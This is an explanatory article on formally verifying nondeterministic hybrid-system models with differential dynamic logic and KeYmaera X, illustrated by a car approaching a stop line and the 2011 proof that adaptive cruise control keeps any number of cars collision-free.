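# Formal verification of nondeterministic models of control systems: adaptive cruise control, aircraft collision avoidance and learned policies

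## What a nondeterministic model is and what a proof about it guarantees

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, usually with a computer checking every step of the proof. For control systems (the software and hardware that steer cars, trains, aircraft and robots), the requirement is usually about motion, such as a car stopping before a line or two aircraft keeping a minimum distance. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists obstacle avoidance for ground robots, railway control and the airborne collision avoidance system ACAS X among the applications.

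All of these are hybrid systems, in which a computer or a pilot makes decisions at separate moments and the vehicle moves continuously between them. Differential equations describe that motion. A deterministic model of such a system gives each state one continuation, while a nondeterministic model permits several actions or outcomes at a step and leaves open which one occurs. The actions that a verified model permits the controller in each state form the control envelope. A safety proof about the model covers every controller that stays inside the envelope, whether an engineer wrote it or a learning algorithm produced it.

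### Hybrid programs

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for stating and proving what holds after the runs of a hybrid system. Its formulas refer to hybrid programs, which are built from seven constructs and can include differential equations as statements.

| Notation | Name | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `x := e` | assignment | x takes the value of e at once |
| `x := *` | arbitrary assignment | x takes any real value |
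| `?Q` | test | if Q is true, the run continues unchanged; if Q is false, the run ends and no longer counts |
| `α; β` | sequence | first α, then β |
| `α ∪ β` | choice | either α or β |
| `α*` | loop | α any number of times, including none |
| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | differential equation | x changes at the rate f(x) for any length of time, including zero, as long as Q stays true |

The test is the construct most likely to mislead a programmer. In ordinary code, a failed check leads to an error message or another branch, but here it removes the run from consideration. Tests can therefore restrict nondeterministic choices. For example, `a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A)` first gives the acceleration any value and then discards the runs in which that value is outside the physical limits. An if-statement is a choice between two branches that begin with opposite tests, so only one can proceed. Platzer's one reason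 for making nondeterminism the default is that tests can always narrow a nondeterministic program until it is deterministic, while there is no comparable way to turn a deterministic program into a nondeterministic one.

### A car before a stop line

Take a car that is approaching a stop line. Its distance from the line is d and its speed is v. At intervals of at most T seconds its controller picks an acceleration a. The controller may always brake at B. It may coast (a = 0) only if vT, the distance the car could cover in a full cycle, plus v²/(2B), the distance it would then need to stop, is no more than the distance left. As a hybrid program, with the starting condition and the safety requirement beside it:

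```
Init   ≡  v ≥ 0, B > 0, T > 0, v² ≤ 2Bd
ctrl   ≡  (a := −B)  ∪  (?(vT + v²/(2B) ≤ d); a := 0)
plant  ≡  t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}
Safe   ≡  d ≥ 0
```

The clock t forces a new decision after at most T seconds, and the condition v ≥ 0 keeps the brakes from driving the car backwards. This model is a simplified version of the stop-sign car in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, a tutorial by Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015). The tutorial's car may also accelerate at a rate A, and its condition for accelerating becomes the coasting condition above when A is zero.

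Suppose v = 20 m/s, B = 5 m/s² and T = 1 s. The car needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop and could cover 20 m in one cycle, so it may coast only if it has at least 60 m left. If it coasts for one second from 60 m, it has the 40 m it needs to stop. At 59 m it must brake. After one second of braking, it is moving at 15 m/s with 41.5 m left. The limit for coasting at 15 m/s is 37.5 m, so the controller may now either coast or keep braking.

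The standard safety formula of dL has the shape

`Init → [(ctrl; plant)*] Safe`

The formula means that if Init holds at the start, then Safe holds after every run of the loop in which the controller acts and the car then moves. The square brackets are the box modality, which covers every number of cycles, every choice of braking or coasting that passes its test, and every cycle length from zero to T. Because the number of cycles has no limit, the formula covers driving of any duration. A box formula concerns only the state in which a run ends. However, Prebet and Platzer (2026) point out in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* that a differential equation may stop at any instant, so a proof about the end of every run is also a proof about every instant of the motion.

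The diamond modality, written with angle brackets, expresses a weaker claim. The formula ⟨α⟩P is true when at least one run of α ends in a state where P holds. From 100 m at 20 m/s, the formula `⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ (d = 0)` is true because the car can coast for three seconds, brake for four and stop at the line. The formula is false with a box in place of the diamond, because in another run the car brakes at once and stops 60 m short. People who verify hybrid systems use the box for safety, the property that something bad never happens, and the diamond for liveness, the property that something wanted eventually happens. For a nondeterministic model, however, a true diamond formula means only that some run of the model reaches the goal. A controller can obey the model without ever producing such a run, so a vehicle that follows a safe model may still not reach its goals.

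### The proof for the stop line

The runs of the car are infinite in number, so nobody could check them one at a time. The axioms of dL take the program apart instead. Two of them matter most here:

`[α ∪ β]P ↔ [α]P ∧ [β]P`

`[?Q]P ↔ (Q → P)`

The upper axiom means that a choice is safe exactly when both of its options are safe. The lower axiom lets us assume that a test succeeded when we prove something about what follows it, which is how the coasting condition becomes an assumption in the proof.

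For the loop somebody has to supply an idea: a loop invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves. The prover then has three obligations to discharge. Init must imply the invariant; one run of ctrl and plant from any state that satisfies the invariant must lead to a state that satisfies it again; and the invariant must imply Safe. The obvious candidate is Safe itself, and it fails. A car 1 m from the line at 20 m/s satisfies d ≥ 0 and will be over the line in about a twentieth of a second, whatever its controller does. The invariant has to be stronger:

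v² ≤ 2Bd

This condition means that the car can still stop in the distance left. Init contains the condition, so it holds at the start. It also implies d ≥ 0, because v² is never negative and B is positive. The remaining step is to prove that the condition still holds after each cycle, whichever of the two options is taken.

If the car brakes for t seconds, its speed becomes v − Bt and its distance d − vt + Bt²/2. The two sides of the invariant become

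(v − Bt)² = v² − 2Bvt + B²t²

2B(d − vt + Bt²/2) = 2Bd − 2Bvt + B²t²

Both have changed by the same amount, so the left side is still no larger than the right.

If the car coasts for t seconds, its speed stays at v and its distance becomes d − vt. The controller lets the car coast only if vT + v²/(2B) ≤ d, which rearranges to v² ≤ 2B(d − vT). Since t is at most T, d − vt is at least d − vT, so the invariant v² ≤ 2B(d − vt) holds at the new distance.

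The argument used no numbers, so it holds for all values of B and T that satisfy Init. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same invariant for a train that must stop before the end of its assigned track, with a controller that either brakes or accelerates.

The braking case also has a shorter proof that does not require solving the differential equation. While the car brakes, 2Bd − v² changes at the rate −2Bv + 2Bv = 0, so it stays constant. Platzer calls conditions proved this way differential invariants. They are essential for more complicated motion, where the solutions often cannot be expressed in real arithmetic.

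### What one proof covers

A controller that a manufacturer would actually install is usually deterministic, and far more detailed than two options and a test. Its link to the verified model is refinement. Prebet and Platzer define it exactly: α ≤ β holds in a state if every state that α can reach from there is also one that β can reach. Safety carries over by an axiom,

`α ≤ β → ([β]P → [α]P)`

They also derive rules for replacing one part of a larger program. With these rules, an engineer who swaps in a new ctrl only has to show that it refines the old one, without redoing the proof for the plant or the loop around it.

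In the stop-line example, suppose a controller coasts whenever the coasting condition holds with 10 m to spare, and otherwise brakes. This controller refines the model, so it is safe, and no further reasoning about motion is needed. Another controller coasts whenever the line is at least 50 m away. At 59 m and 20 m/s it coasts, and a second later the car has 39 m left but needs 40 m to stop. Comparing this controller with the envelope exposes the fault at 59 m, when the car can still stop in time.

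If the general model is safe, the specific controller is too, but reachability carries over only in the opposite direction. If some run of the specific controller reaches the line, the general model has such a run too. The general model can also have such a run when the specific controller has none. For example, the controller that always brakes is a valid refinement, but it stops the car well short of the line.

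Nondeterminism also makes the proof easier. Quesel and colleagues compare two ways of modelling brakes. A realistic equation adds five variables (braking torque, the mass of the car, static friction, rolling friction and aerodynamic drag), and the computation needed to decide the resulting arithmetic can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. The alternative lets the deceleration be any value between a guaranteed minimum b and a maximum B. This cruder model adds only one variable and covers every braking system whose deceleration stays in that range, but it makes the controller more cautious because the proof has to assume the weakest braking. If the brakes of the car at the stop line guarantee only 4 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², the coasting limit at 20 m/s rises from 60 m to 70 m, even on days when the brakes deliver 5 m/s².

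### The controller's choices and the world's

Hybrid programs use the same notation for choices the controller makes, such as whether to brake or coast, and for things it does not control, such as the exact length of a cycle or the strength of the brakes on a given day. In Fulton and Platzer's model of a straight-line car, in *Safe AI for CPS*, the controller chooses between accelerating and braking, and then an arbitrary assignment and a test add a disturbance of any size within fixed bounds to the car's acceleration. Modellers treat other drivers in much the same way. As Platzer remarks, it is hard to know exactly what the car in front will do and when.

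Inside a box modality, it makes no difference whether a choice belongs to the controller or to the world, because the proof must cover every combination. The distinction matters once the proof is finished. Engineers can narrow the controller's choices at will because they build the controller. Narrowing the world's choices is also a formal refinement and also preserves the model's safety, but the real road may not match the narrower model. A bound on a disturbance, or on T, is therefore an assumption that needs evidence from outside the logic.

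Neither a nondeterministic model nor a proof about it uses probabilities. Fulton and Platzer argue that a safety analysis has no good reason to ignore a disturbance with a 5% probability, because it may well occur during a long drive. An engineer who will accept a probabilistic answer needs a different kind of model.

### What the prover checks and what it takes on trust

KeYmaera, first released in 2007, was the first theorem prover built specifically for hybrid systems. Its successor, KeYmaera X, was written from scratch and followed in 2015. Both apply the rules of dL and search for proofs automatically. When the search gets stuck, a user can help, most often by supplying a loop invariant. Some need for help is unavoidable because no algorithm can decide every dL formula.

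Users who help the prover by supplying an invariant don't have to be trusted, because a wrong invariant leaves an obligation that the prover cannot discharge, and the proof fails. The code that decides whether a proof step is legitimate does have to be trusted. *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2020) reports roughly 136,000 lines of such code in the original KeYmaera. The loop rule is one example of where that code can go wrong. The original prover could carry the surrounding assumptions along whenever it applied a rule, which is harmless for most rules but unsound for loops unless the programmer takes special precautions. For example, "the car is 100 m from the line" is true at the start and false a second later, so a proof that kept it as an assumption in every cycle could establish a false conclusion.

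KeYmaera X confines the code that soundness depends on to a core of under 2,000 lines. A bug in the proof search or the user interface can therefore prevent the user from completing a proof, but it cannot make the prover accept a false formula as a theorem. Platzer reports that the soundness of the calculus itself has been confirmed in two independent proof assistants, Isabelle/HOL and Coq. According to Prebet and Platzer, the core now supports refinement, so the prover can check a claim such as α ≤ β directly.

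A KeYmaera X proof still relies on the correctness of outside solvers for its arithmetic. Applying the axioms reduces claims about programs to statements about real numbers, like the inequalities for the stop line, and KeYmaera X sends these to Mathematica or Z3. For some statements it can check a certificate instead of relying on the solver's result, but Platzer writes that in practice this works only for problems of medium complexity.

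The larger risk is that the model doesn't match the real system. Platzer points out that renaming the file bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx and proving the model in it would not make any car safer. The stop-line proof assumes that the brakes deliver B even on a wet road, that distance and speed are measured exactly, and that the computer never takes longer than T. Runtime monitors, which compare the vehicle's actual behavior with the model, can detect some violations of these assumptions.

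Some modelling mistakes are harder to notice because they make the proof easier. Suppose the modeller in the stop-line example adds d ≥ 0 to the condition on the differential equation because the car is not supposed to cross the line. The model then stops all motion at the line, whatever the controller does, so a controller that only ever coasts is provably safe. Quesel and colleagues show the same effect with a cruise control, where a controller that always accelerates passes the proof if the condition on the motion limits the speed to the target speed. They fix this by letting the motion continue on both sides of the boundary, in two overlapping regions, so that the faulty controller can no longer be proved safe. An impossible test such as `?(a² < 0)` also makes the proof meaningless, since it removes every run, and any claim about all runs is true when there are none. They advise modellers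 to keep at least one branch of the controller free of tests, as the braking branch is here. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) addresses such mistakes.

### Testing and bounded-time analysis

A test covers a single run, with one starting distance, one sequence of decisions and one set of cycle lengths. However many tests a controller passes, other runs remain untested. Falsification is a more targeted form of testing that searches for an input that leads to a violation. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) rates it as effective for finding bugs but classes it among the methods with weaker guarantees than verification, because a violation may exist even if the search finds none.

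A failed proof can also yield a counterexample, and sometimes it can point to the condition that the model is missing. Quesel and colleagues delete the distance condition from their stop-sign controller and attempt the proof again. KeYmaera produces a counterexample in which a car 23 units before the sign, travelling at a speed of 986, accelerates and passes the sign within a tenth of a time unit. These values are unrealistic, but the starting conditions allow them. The attempt also leaves one unproved inequality that does not contradict the assumptions and is almost identical to the deleted condition: B ≥ v²/(2(S − p)), where S is the position of the sign and p that of the car.

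Reachability analysis is a closer alternative to theorem proving, because it covers whole sets of runs. A tool starts from a set of states, computes an enclosure of everything the system can reach within a given time, and checks that the enclosure contains no unsafe state. The method is largely automatic and can handle systems of higher dimension than a theorem prover can easily manage. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes three drawbacks of tools that build the enclosure from zonotopes, geometric shapes that make it efficient to compute. The computation covers only a finite time, floating-point rounding errors may conceal a violation, and no such tool has a formally verified implementation.

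An enclosure for the first ten seconds of the approach to the stop line covers later times only if all the states at the end of a cycle lie inside the set from which the cycle began. In that case, later cycles reach no new states, and the set is a loop invariant found numerically. Hellwig and colleagues use a fast, unverified tool to compute a candidate set and its control envelope. KeYmaera X then proves that one cycle from the set stays safe throughout and ends inside the set again.

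## Cruise control for any number of cars: the 2011 proof

An adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Unlike the stop line, this obstacle moves, and someone else controls it. *Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) proves that cars under such a control never collide, however many cars and lanes the highway has, even while cars enter, leave and change lanes. Earlier results were narrower. The paper discusses, for example, a cruise control verified for two cars, with a method that does not scale to arbitrarily many, and a safety proof for a string of vehicles that all start braking at the same instant.

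### Two cars on one lane

The leader l drives in front and the follower f behind it, each with a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a. No car can accelerate faster than A. An emergency stop produces a deceleration of at least b and at most B, since some cars have better brakes than others. The constant ε is the longest time between two decisions (T in the stop-line example). As a hybrid program, the model looks like this:

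```
leader    ≡  a_l := *; ?(−B ≤ a_l ≤ A)
follower  ≡  (a_f := *; ?(−B ≤ a_f ≤ −b))
          ∪  (?Safe; a_f := *; ?(−B ≤ a_f ≤ A))
          ∪  (?(v_f = 0); a_f := 0)
motion    ≡  t := 0; {x_f′ = v_f, v_f′ = a_f, x_l′ = v_l, v_l′ = a_l, t′ = 1
                      &  v_f ≥ 0 ∧ v_l ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}
system    ≡  (leader; follower; motion)*
```

The leader may take any acceleration from −B to A, without regard to the car behind. The follower may always brake, with any deceleration between b and B, so a human driver can override the automatic system by braking at any time. The follower may choose any acceleration from −B to A only if the condition Safe holds. If it has stopped, it may also stand still. The model needs this last option because a stopped car that is still set to brake would have a negative speed an instant later, which the condition v_f ≥ 0 rules out, so no time could pass.

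The follower's controller uses the leader's position and speed but not its acceleration. The leader may therefore brake just as the follower starts to accelerate, and the controller detects this only at its next control decision. The model does not specify which of the permitted accelerations the follower should take, but a controller from 2013 does so with an explicit acceleration function.

### Where the safety condition comes from

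Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, with A = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s² and half a second between decisions. The leader starts braking at 8 m/s² just as the follower starts accelerating at 2 m/s². By its next decision, the follower has travelled 15.25 m and is moving at 31 m/s. It then brakes at 6 m/s², the least its brakes guarantee, and would need about 80 m to stop. The leader stops 56.25 m from where it began braking, and the follower hits it at about 10 m/s.

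To rule this out, the follower's stopping point has to lie behind the leader's in the worst case. For the leader, the worst case is the strongest possible braking, because it leaves the follower the least room. The leader then stops at

x_l + v_l²/(2B)

For the follower, the worst case is a full cycle of maximum acceleration and then the weakest brakes. During the cycle it covers εv_f + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v_f + Aε. The distance it needs to stop from that speed is

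(v_f + Aε)²/(2b) = v_f²/(2b) + (A/b)(εv_f + Aε²/2)

The bracket on the right is the distance covered during the cycle. Multiplied by A/b, it gives the additional braking distance for the speed gained in the cycle. Adding the follower's position, the distance covered in the cycle and the braking distance gives the condition:

Safe ≡ x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

For two cars at 30 m/s, the required gap breaks down as follows.

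| Part of the gap | ε = 0.5 s | ε = 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| follower's braking distance from 30 m/s | 75.00 m | 75.00 m |
| distance covered in one cycle at full acceleration | 15.25 m | 3.01 m |
| additional braking distance for the speed gained | 5.08 m | 1.00 m |
| leader's braking distance | −56.25 m | −56.25 m |
| the gap must exceed | 39.08 m | 22.76 m |

Faster sensors and computers reduce only the values in the two middle rows. Even with ε = 0, the gap would have to exceed 18.75 m, because the follower's brakes may be weaker than the leader's. If every car braked at exactly 6 m/s², that 18.75 m would not be needed, and a gap of 20.3 m would be enough for ε = 0.5 s.

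Quesel and colleagues derive the same expression for their stop sign, which is equivalent to a leader with speed zero. They warn against adding a fixed margin to the condition for a controller that reacts instantly. The distance covered in a cycle grows with speed, so no fixed margin is large enough for every speed.

The condition is also more cautious than necessary because it assumes acceleration at A for the whole cycle, even if the follower will only coast. At a gap of 36 m, the follower could safely coast for half a second, which requires just over 33.75 m, but the 2011 model allows it only to brake at 6 to 8 m/s². *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) reuses the correction term but replaces A with the chosen acceleration, so its model permits coasting here.

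### The invariant "safely behind"

Safe cannot serve as the loop invariant, because it does not have to hold all the time. A follower that has just used up its margin violates Safe and must brake, but it is in no danger yet. The invariant is a weaker condition, which Loos and colleagues call "safely behind" and write f ≪ l. For a follower that is not ahead of its leader, it means that neither car is moving backwards and that

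x_f < x_l and x_f + v_f²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

The invariant, "safely behind", means that the follower would stop behind the leader if both cars braked now, the follower at the weakest rate and the leader at the strongest. It describes only the present state, so neither ε nor A occurs in the formula. Safe guarantees that the state will still be acceptable at the next decision, whatever the follower chooses now. At 30 m/s and ε = 0.5 s, the invariant holds for any gap above 18.75 m and Safe for any gap above 39.08 m. Between these two distances, the follower has to brake. Below 18.75 m the proof no longer applies, since a full stop by the leader could cause a crash even if the follower reacted at once.

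The theorem for two cars is

`(f ≪ l) → [system](f ≪ l)`

The reason it holds is easiest to see from the two stopping points. The leader's stopping point, x_l + v_l²/(2B), moves at the rate v_l(1 + a_l/B). Since a_l is never below −B, this rate is never negative, so nothing the leader does can bring its stopping point closer to the follower. What happens to the follower's stopping point, x_f + v_f²/(2b), depends on its choice:

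- If the follower brakes, the point moves at the rate v_f(1 + a_f/b). This is zero or negative, because a_f is at most −b.
- If the follower stands still, the point stays where it is.
- If the follower chooses freely, the point can move forward, but in one cycle by at most (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f). Safe has already set that distance aside.

The follower's stopping point therefore always stays behind the leader's, which also keeps the cars from colliding. At the moment of contact, the follower would have to be moving at least as fast as the leader. Because the follower's brakes may be weaker, its stopping point could not then be behind the leader's.

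The KeYmaera proof is longer. Loos and colleagues split the cycle into fifteen cases, according to whether the leader brakes, coasts or accelerates and which option the follower takes. They began with the most dangerous case, in which the leader brakes at B and the follower accelerates at A. For this case they supplied an intermediate formula by hand, a version of Safe with the elapsed time t in place of ε, and KeYmaera did most of the remaining proof automatically. The milder cases followed by monotonicity, since cars that stay apart when the leader brakes at B also stay apart when it brakes less.

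### From two cars to a full lane

With more cars, a car in the middle of a lane may be trapped if the car ahead slows down while the car behind speeds up. Lane changes can cause a similar problem. One way to make room for a merging car is to ask the car behind the gap to slow down and the car ahead of it to speed up. But if two cars merge at the same time, one ahead of a third car and one behind it, the third car is asked to speed up and slow down at once.

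The model avoids both problems by making each car responsible only for the distance in front of it, so no car has to speed up to prevent a collision. A car in the middle can always brake at any rate, because the car behind keeps enough distance even for braking at B.

To prove this for every number of cars, Loos and colleagues needed a richer language. With a separate variable for each car's position, a proof might cover five cars, but not any number. Platzer (2012), in *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems*, sets out a logic in which variables take an argument. The term x(i) stands for the position of car i, and a statement such as

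`∀i:C  v(i)′ = a(i)`

makes the speeds of all cars change at once, each according to its own acceleration (C is the collection of all cars). Assignments can also apply to all cars together, and a program can add a new car while it runs. One program then describes a road with any number of cars, even a changing number.

Platzer also explains why two simpler approaches fail. Writing out the model for 100 cars is impractical because the computation most verification methods need grows at least exponentially with the number of participants. Checking every group of four neighbouring cars takes less computation but does not prove that all the cars together are safe. One group may be safe because a certain car speeds up, while an overlapping group may be safe because the same car slows down.

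In the lane model, every car i runs the follower's program from the two-car model, with car L(i) as its leader. A stationary car marks the end of the lane. Loos and colleagues define L(i) by a formula as the car ahead of i with no other car in between, so they don't have to store the leader's identity in a variable and prove that every lane change updates it correctly.

The two-car theorem applies to each neighbouring pair because the leader in that theorem may do anything its engine and brakes allow. Any car can therefore be the leader, including one that is itself following another. The proof for each pair can ignore the other cars, since each controller reads only its own car's state and that of the car ahead, and sets only its own car's acceleration.

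Each car must also be safely behind the cars further ahead, which will matter when a car between them leaves. Loos and colleagues call these the transitive leaders of car i and define the property with a small program that moves along the lane:

`[k := i; (k := L(k))*](i ≪ k)`

Nothing physical happens in this program. It starts with k at car i and jumps to the next car ahead any number of times, and the box requires i to be safely behind k wherever it stops. To prove the property, it is enough to show that "safely behind" is transitive. Suppose i is safely behind j and j is safely behind k. Then

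x(i) + v(i)²/(2b) < x(j) + v(j)²/(2B) ≤ x(j) + v(j)²/(2b) < x(k) + v(k)²/(2B)

The middle step holds because b is at most B. If car i can stop behind a hard-braking j, it can also stop behind a hard-braking k.

Reaction delays therefore cannot build up along a column of cars until two collide, as they can in some models. With ε = 0.5 s, the tenth car may begin to brake as late as 4.5 s after the first. But it is far enough behind the ninth to avoid a collision even if the ninth brakes as hard as it can, whenever and for whatever reason it does so.

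The equations of motion appear only in the two-car part of the proof, so an engineer who changes the controller has to redo that part but not the argument for the whole lane.

### Entering, leaving and changing lanes

In a single lane, a car appears when it merges in and disappears when it moves away. The model gives each car an existence bit, which is 1 while the car is on the lane and 0 otherwise. At the start of each cycle, any number of cars may leave and any number may enter.

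A car can leave the lane at any time without endangering the cars that remain in it, because by transitivity the car behind it is already safely behind its new leader. A car can enter only if it will be safely behind the car ahead and the car behind will be safely behind it. At 30 m/s, this requires a gap of more than 18.75 m on each side. A car that enters at 20 m/s in front of one doing 30 m/s needs a gap of more than 50 m behind it.

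These distances prevent collisions but can require uncomfortably hard braking. If a car enters with 20 m in front and 20 m behind, and ε is 0.5 s, both it and the car behind violate Safe and have to brake at 6 m/s² or more.

The model allows a cycle to take zero time, so several cars can enter at the same instant. The model processes them one after another, so each check includes the cars that entered earlier. On a real road, two cars heading for the same gap from opposite sides would each need information about the other.

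For a highway with several lanes, the model gives each car an existence bit for every lane. A car that changes lanes appears on the new lane, occupies both for a while and then disappears from the old one. The final theorem is that if every car on every lane starts safely behind its leader, every car stays safely behind all the cars ahead of it on each lane. The proof applies the single-lane result to each lane separately, on the grounds that lanes affect each other only when cars enter or leave.

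This last step is the least supported part of the argument. A car halfway through a lane change has two leaders but only one acceleration, and it may speed up only if Safe holds for both. The published proof relies on the controllers of different lanes being independent and does not treat such a car separately.

### What the computer checked

KeYmaera checked only the two-car theorem, because it could not handle the quantified logic. The extension from two cars to a highway was proved on paper. Later in 2011, Renshaw, Loos and Platzer described that proof as formal but fully manual in *Distributed Theorem Proving for Distributed Hybrid Systems*. They built a new prover for the quantified logic, KeYmaeraD, and used it for the first computer-checked proof of collision freedom for arbitrarily many cars. A script of about 400 lines directs the proof, which runs in 40 seconds on a laptop. The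 two-car proof in KeYmaera had taken hundreds of manual interactions.

The computer-checked theorem covers only a single lane, which cars may enter and leave. The theorem for several lanes has been proved only by hand. Renshaw and colleagues also assume that each car knows the position and speed of every car on the lane, and that all cars accelerate at exactly A and brake at exactly B. Their model therefore excludes unequal brakes, which account for 18.75 m of the gap at 30 m/s.

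Mistakes can enter even when a computer checks the proof. The researchers first proved a version whose invariant lacked the condition x(i) < x(j), then realised that this invariant did not obviously imply the safety they wanted. They added the condition and proved the model again with only small changes to the script. The printed paper also stated the loop rule in the unsound form that the original KeYmaera had to guard against. KeYmaeraD used the correct rule, and an erratum in 2012 fixed the text.

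### The assumptions and which of them later proofs relaxed

Some press reports exaggerated the results, according to the researchers' project page, Symbolaris' *Case Study*. The theorem is about a model that differs from a real highway in several ways.

**Sensing.** The proof assumes that each car knows which car is its leader and receives exact positions and speeds at least every ε seconds. An error of 2 m can break the guarantee. At 30 m/s and a true gap of 38 m, a sensor that reports 40 m would let the follower accelerate. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) relaxes the assumption of exact readings for robots whose sensors have bounded errors. With moving obstacles, its basic guarantee is only that the robot is stationary whenever a collision happens, because an obstacle can still run into a parked robot.

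In the 2011 model, all cars make their decisions at the same moments. In Prebet and colleagues' model, the other car can change its acceleration at any time, while the controlled car decides at irregular intervals of at most T seconds.

In the 2011 model, a new acceleration takes effect instantly and then stays exactly as set. Quesel and colleagues allow for disturbances such as a slippery road, which can reduce the effective braking from b to bd for some factor d, and Mitsch and colleagues allow for bounded errors in the robot's actuators. Neither change covers brakes that take time to build up force. The 2011 model can allow for that delay only with a larger ε.

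The cars in the model move along a straight line, without the sideways motion of a lane change. Mitsch and colleagues verify motion in the plane. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) covers robots that follow circular arcs and allows some deviation, because no real robot follows a curve perfectly, but its guarantees again assume perfect sensing.

The model represents each car as a point. Loos and colleagues note that adding the car's length to the follower's position corrects this. For a car 4.5 m long, this raises the required distance between the two reference points from 39.1 m to 43.6 m. Prebet and colleagues include the length in their model from the start.

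The braking bounds b and B must hold for every car on the road, and the wider the range between them, the longer the gaps must be. If rain could reduce the weakest braking to 4 m/s² while some cars still managed 8 m/s², the gap at 30 m/s and ε = 0.5 s would have to exceed 79 m, about twice the distance on a dry road. If one car could brake at 10 m/s² but B were still set to 8 m/s², its stopping distance from 30 m/s would be 11.25 m shorter than the one used to calculate the gap behind it. Later models still need such bounds, although Prebet and colleagues let the braking force vary within them during a drive.

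The theorem for the highway also assumes that every car obeys the model. The two-car theorem allows the leader to brake without warning, but a driver who cuts in 10 m ahead at the same speed creates a state that would have failed the entry check. The proof guarantees nothing from that state, even if everyone drives perfectly afterwards.

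## Why a safe model does not say how to drive: the 2013 cruise controller

The 2011 theorem covers a follower that brakes to a stop at the start of the journey and never moves again, because this follower always stays within the control envelope.

### A proof without a goal

The safety formula requires only that the follower is behind its leader after every run. It contains no destination or target speed, and it does not rank the permitted actions. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 60 m apart, with A = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s² and half a second between decisions, the follower may choose any acceleration from −8 to 2 m/s². The proof covers full braking and full throttle equally.

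Mitsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with two trivial robot controllers: one that never moves, and is therefore safe, and one that heads for its goal at full speed and ignores every obstacle. Proving that a single controller is safe and also reaches its goal is much harder, because the robot repeatedly has to stop to stay safe. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), note more generally that a verification result establishes a set of safe actions but usually doesn't help pick the most efficient one, so they use a learning algorithm to choose among them.

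Before a verified model can run as software, an engineer has to settle everything it leaves open. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, do this for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Mobileye uses as the basis for its self-driving car. The RSS safe following distance is equivalent to the one in the 2011 model. They list four open choices: whether to drive freely or brake when the gap is exactly at the limit, which acceleration to take within the bounds, how long a control cycle lasts, and when the program ends. They then prove that one controller for free driving, in which the rear car always accelerates as hard as it can while the front car brakes as hard as it can, is a refinement of the model. The proof is valid and the controller makes a good test case, but it would be unpleasant for anyone riding in the rear car.

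### Progress needs assumptions about other drivers

On a single lane, no controller that avoids collisions can guarantee that the follower reaches the next exit, because the leader may stop before the exit and stay there. A proof that the follower arrives therefore needs an assumption about the leader, for example that it never drives slower than some minimum speed. The safety proof doesn't need such an assumption, because the follower can avoid a collision by staying behind the stopped leader.

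Writing the claim with a diamond instead of a box does not solve the problem. A diamond formula needs only one run in which the follower arrives, and the leader's accelerations are among the choices in that run. The formula is therefore true even if the follower can arrive only when the leader happens to accelerate in a way that allows it.

Mitsch and colleagues work through the extra assumptions for a robot that has to cross an intersection while an obstacle approaches on the other road. An obstacle that stops in the middle could block the robot forever, so they give it a minimum speed, V_min. They can then prove that every run gets the robot across by a deadline. For example, an obstacle 20 m from the crossing with a V_min of 2 m/s may take up to 10 s to get there. A robot standing 8 m from the crossing, with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², then needs a little over 4 s more, plus one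 control cycle. The deadline grows without limit as V_min approaches zero.

Guaranteeing something about every run also leaves the controller less freedom. In their model of a robot that drives to a waypoint, the robot may at first brake at any time, so the theorem guarantees only that at least one run enters the goal region and that no run goes past it. The version with a deadline removes the unconditional permission to brake or stand still. The robot must accelerate fully for as long as it can without overshooting the goal.

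Driving rules have the same gap. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes a car that has to pull over and stop at a given place on the shoulder. Keeping the RSS distances is necessary for this but not enough. An extension called goal-aware RSS splits the manoeuvre into steps, such as single lane changes, and works backwards from the final stop to find the conditions under which each step succeeds. Its formulas, which *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains, have the shape

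`[P] α [Q] : S`

This means that if P holds at the start, then α terminates with Q true, and S holds throughout. Here Q is the goal and S is freedom from collisions, so the engineer has to prove that the system reaches its goal without colliding. *A Parametric Model for Near-Optimal Online Synthesis with Robust Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (2025) adds near-optimal performance to these two requirements, for controllers computed while the system runs.

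### What the worst case forbids

A safe model that specifies no goal can still forbid actions that would help achieve one, because the proof has to assume the worst behaviour within the bounds. The basic conditions of Mitsch and colleagues allow for a full cycle of maximum acceleration. Under these conditions, a robot that can accelerate and brake at 1 m/s², decides every 0.05 s and is 0.25 m from an obstacle may drive freely at up to 0.61 m/s if the obstacle cannot move. If the obstacle might move at 1 m/s, the limit drops to 0.13 m/s. If it might move at 2.5 m/s, the robot may not start at all, even if the obstacle is a chair that will stay still.

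The 2011 cruise control has the same weakness: at some gaps it makes the follower brake although coasting would be safe.

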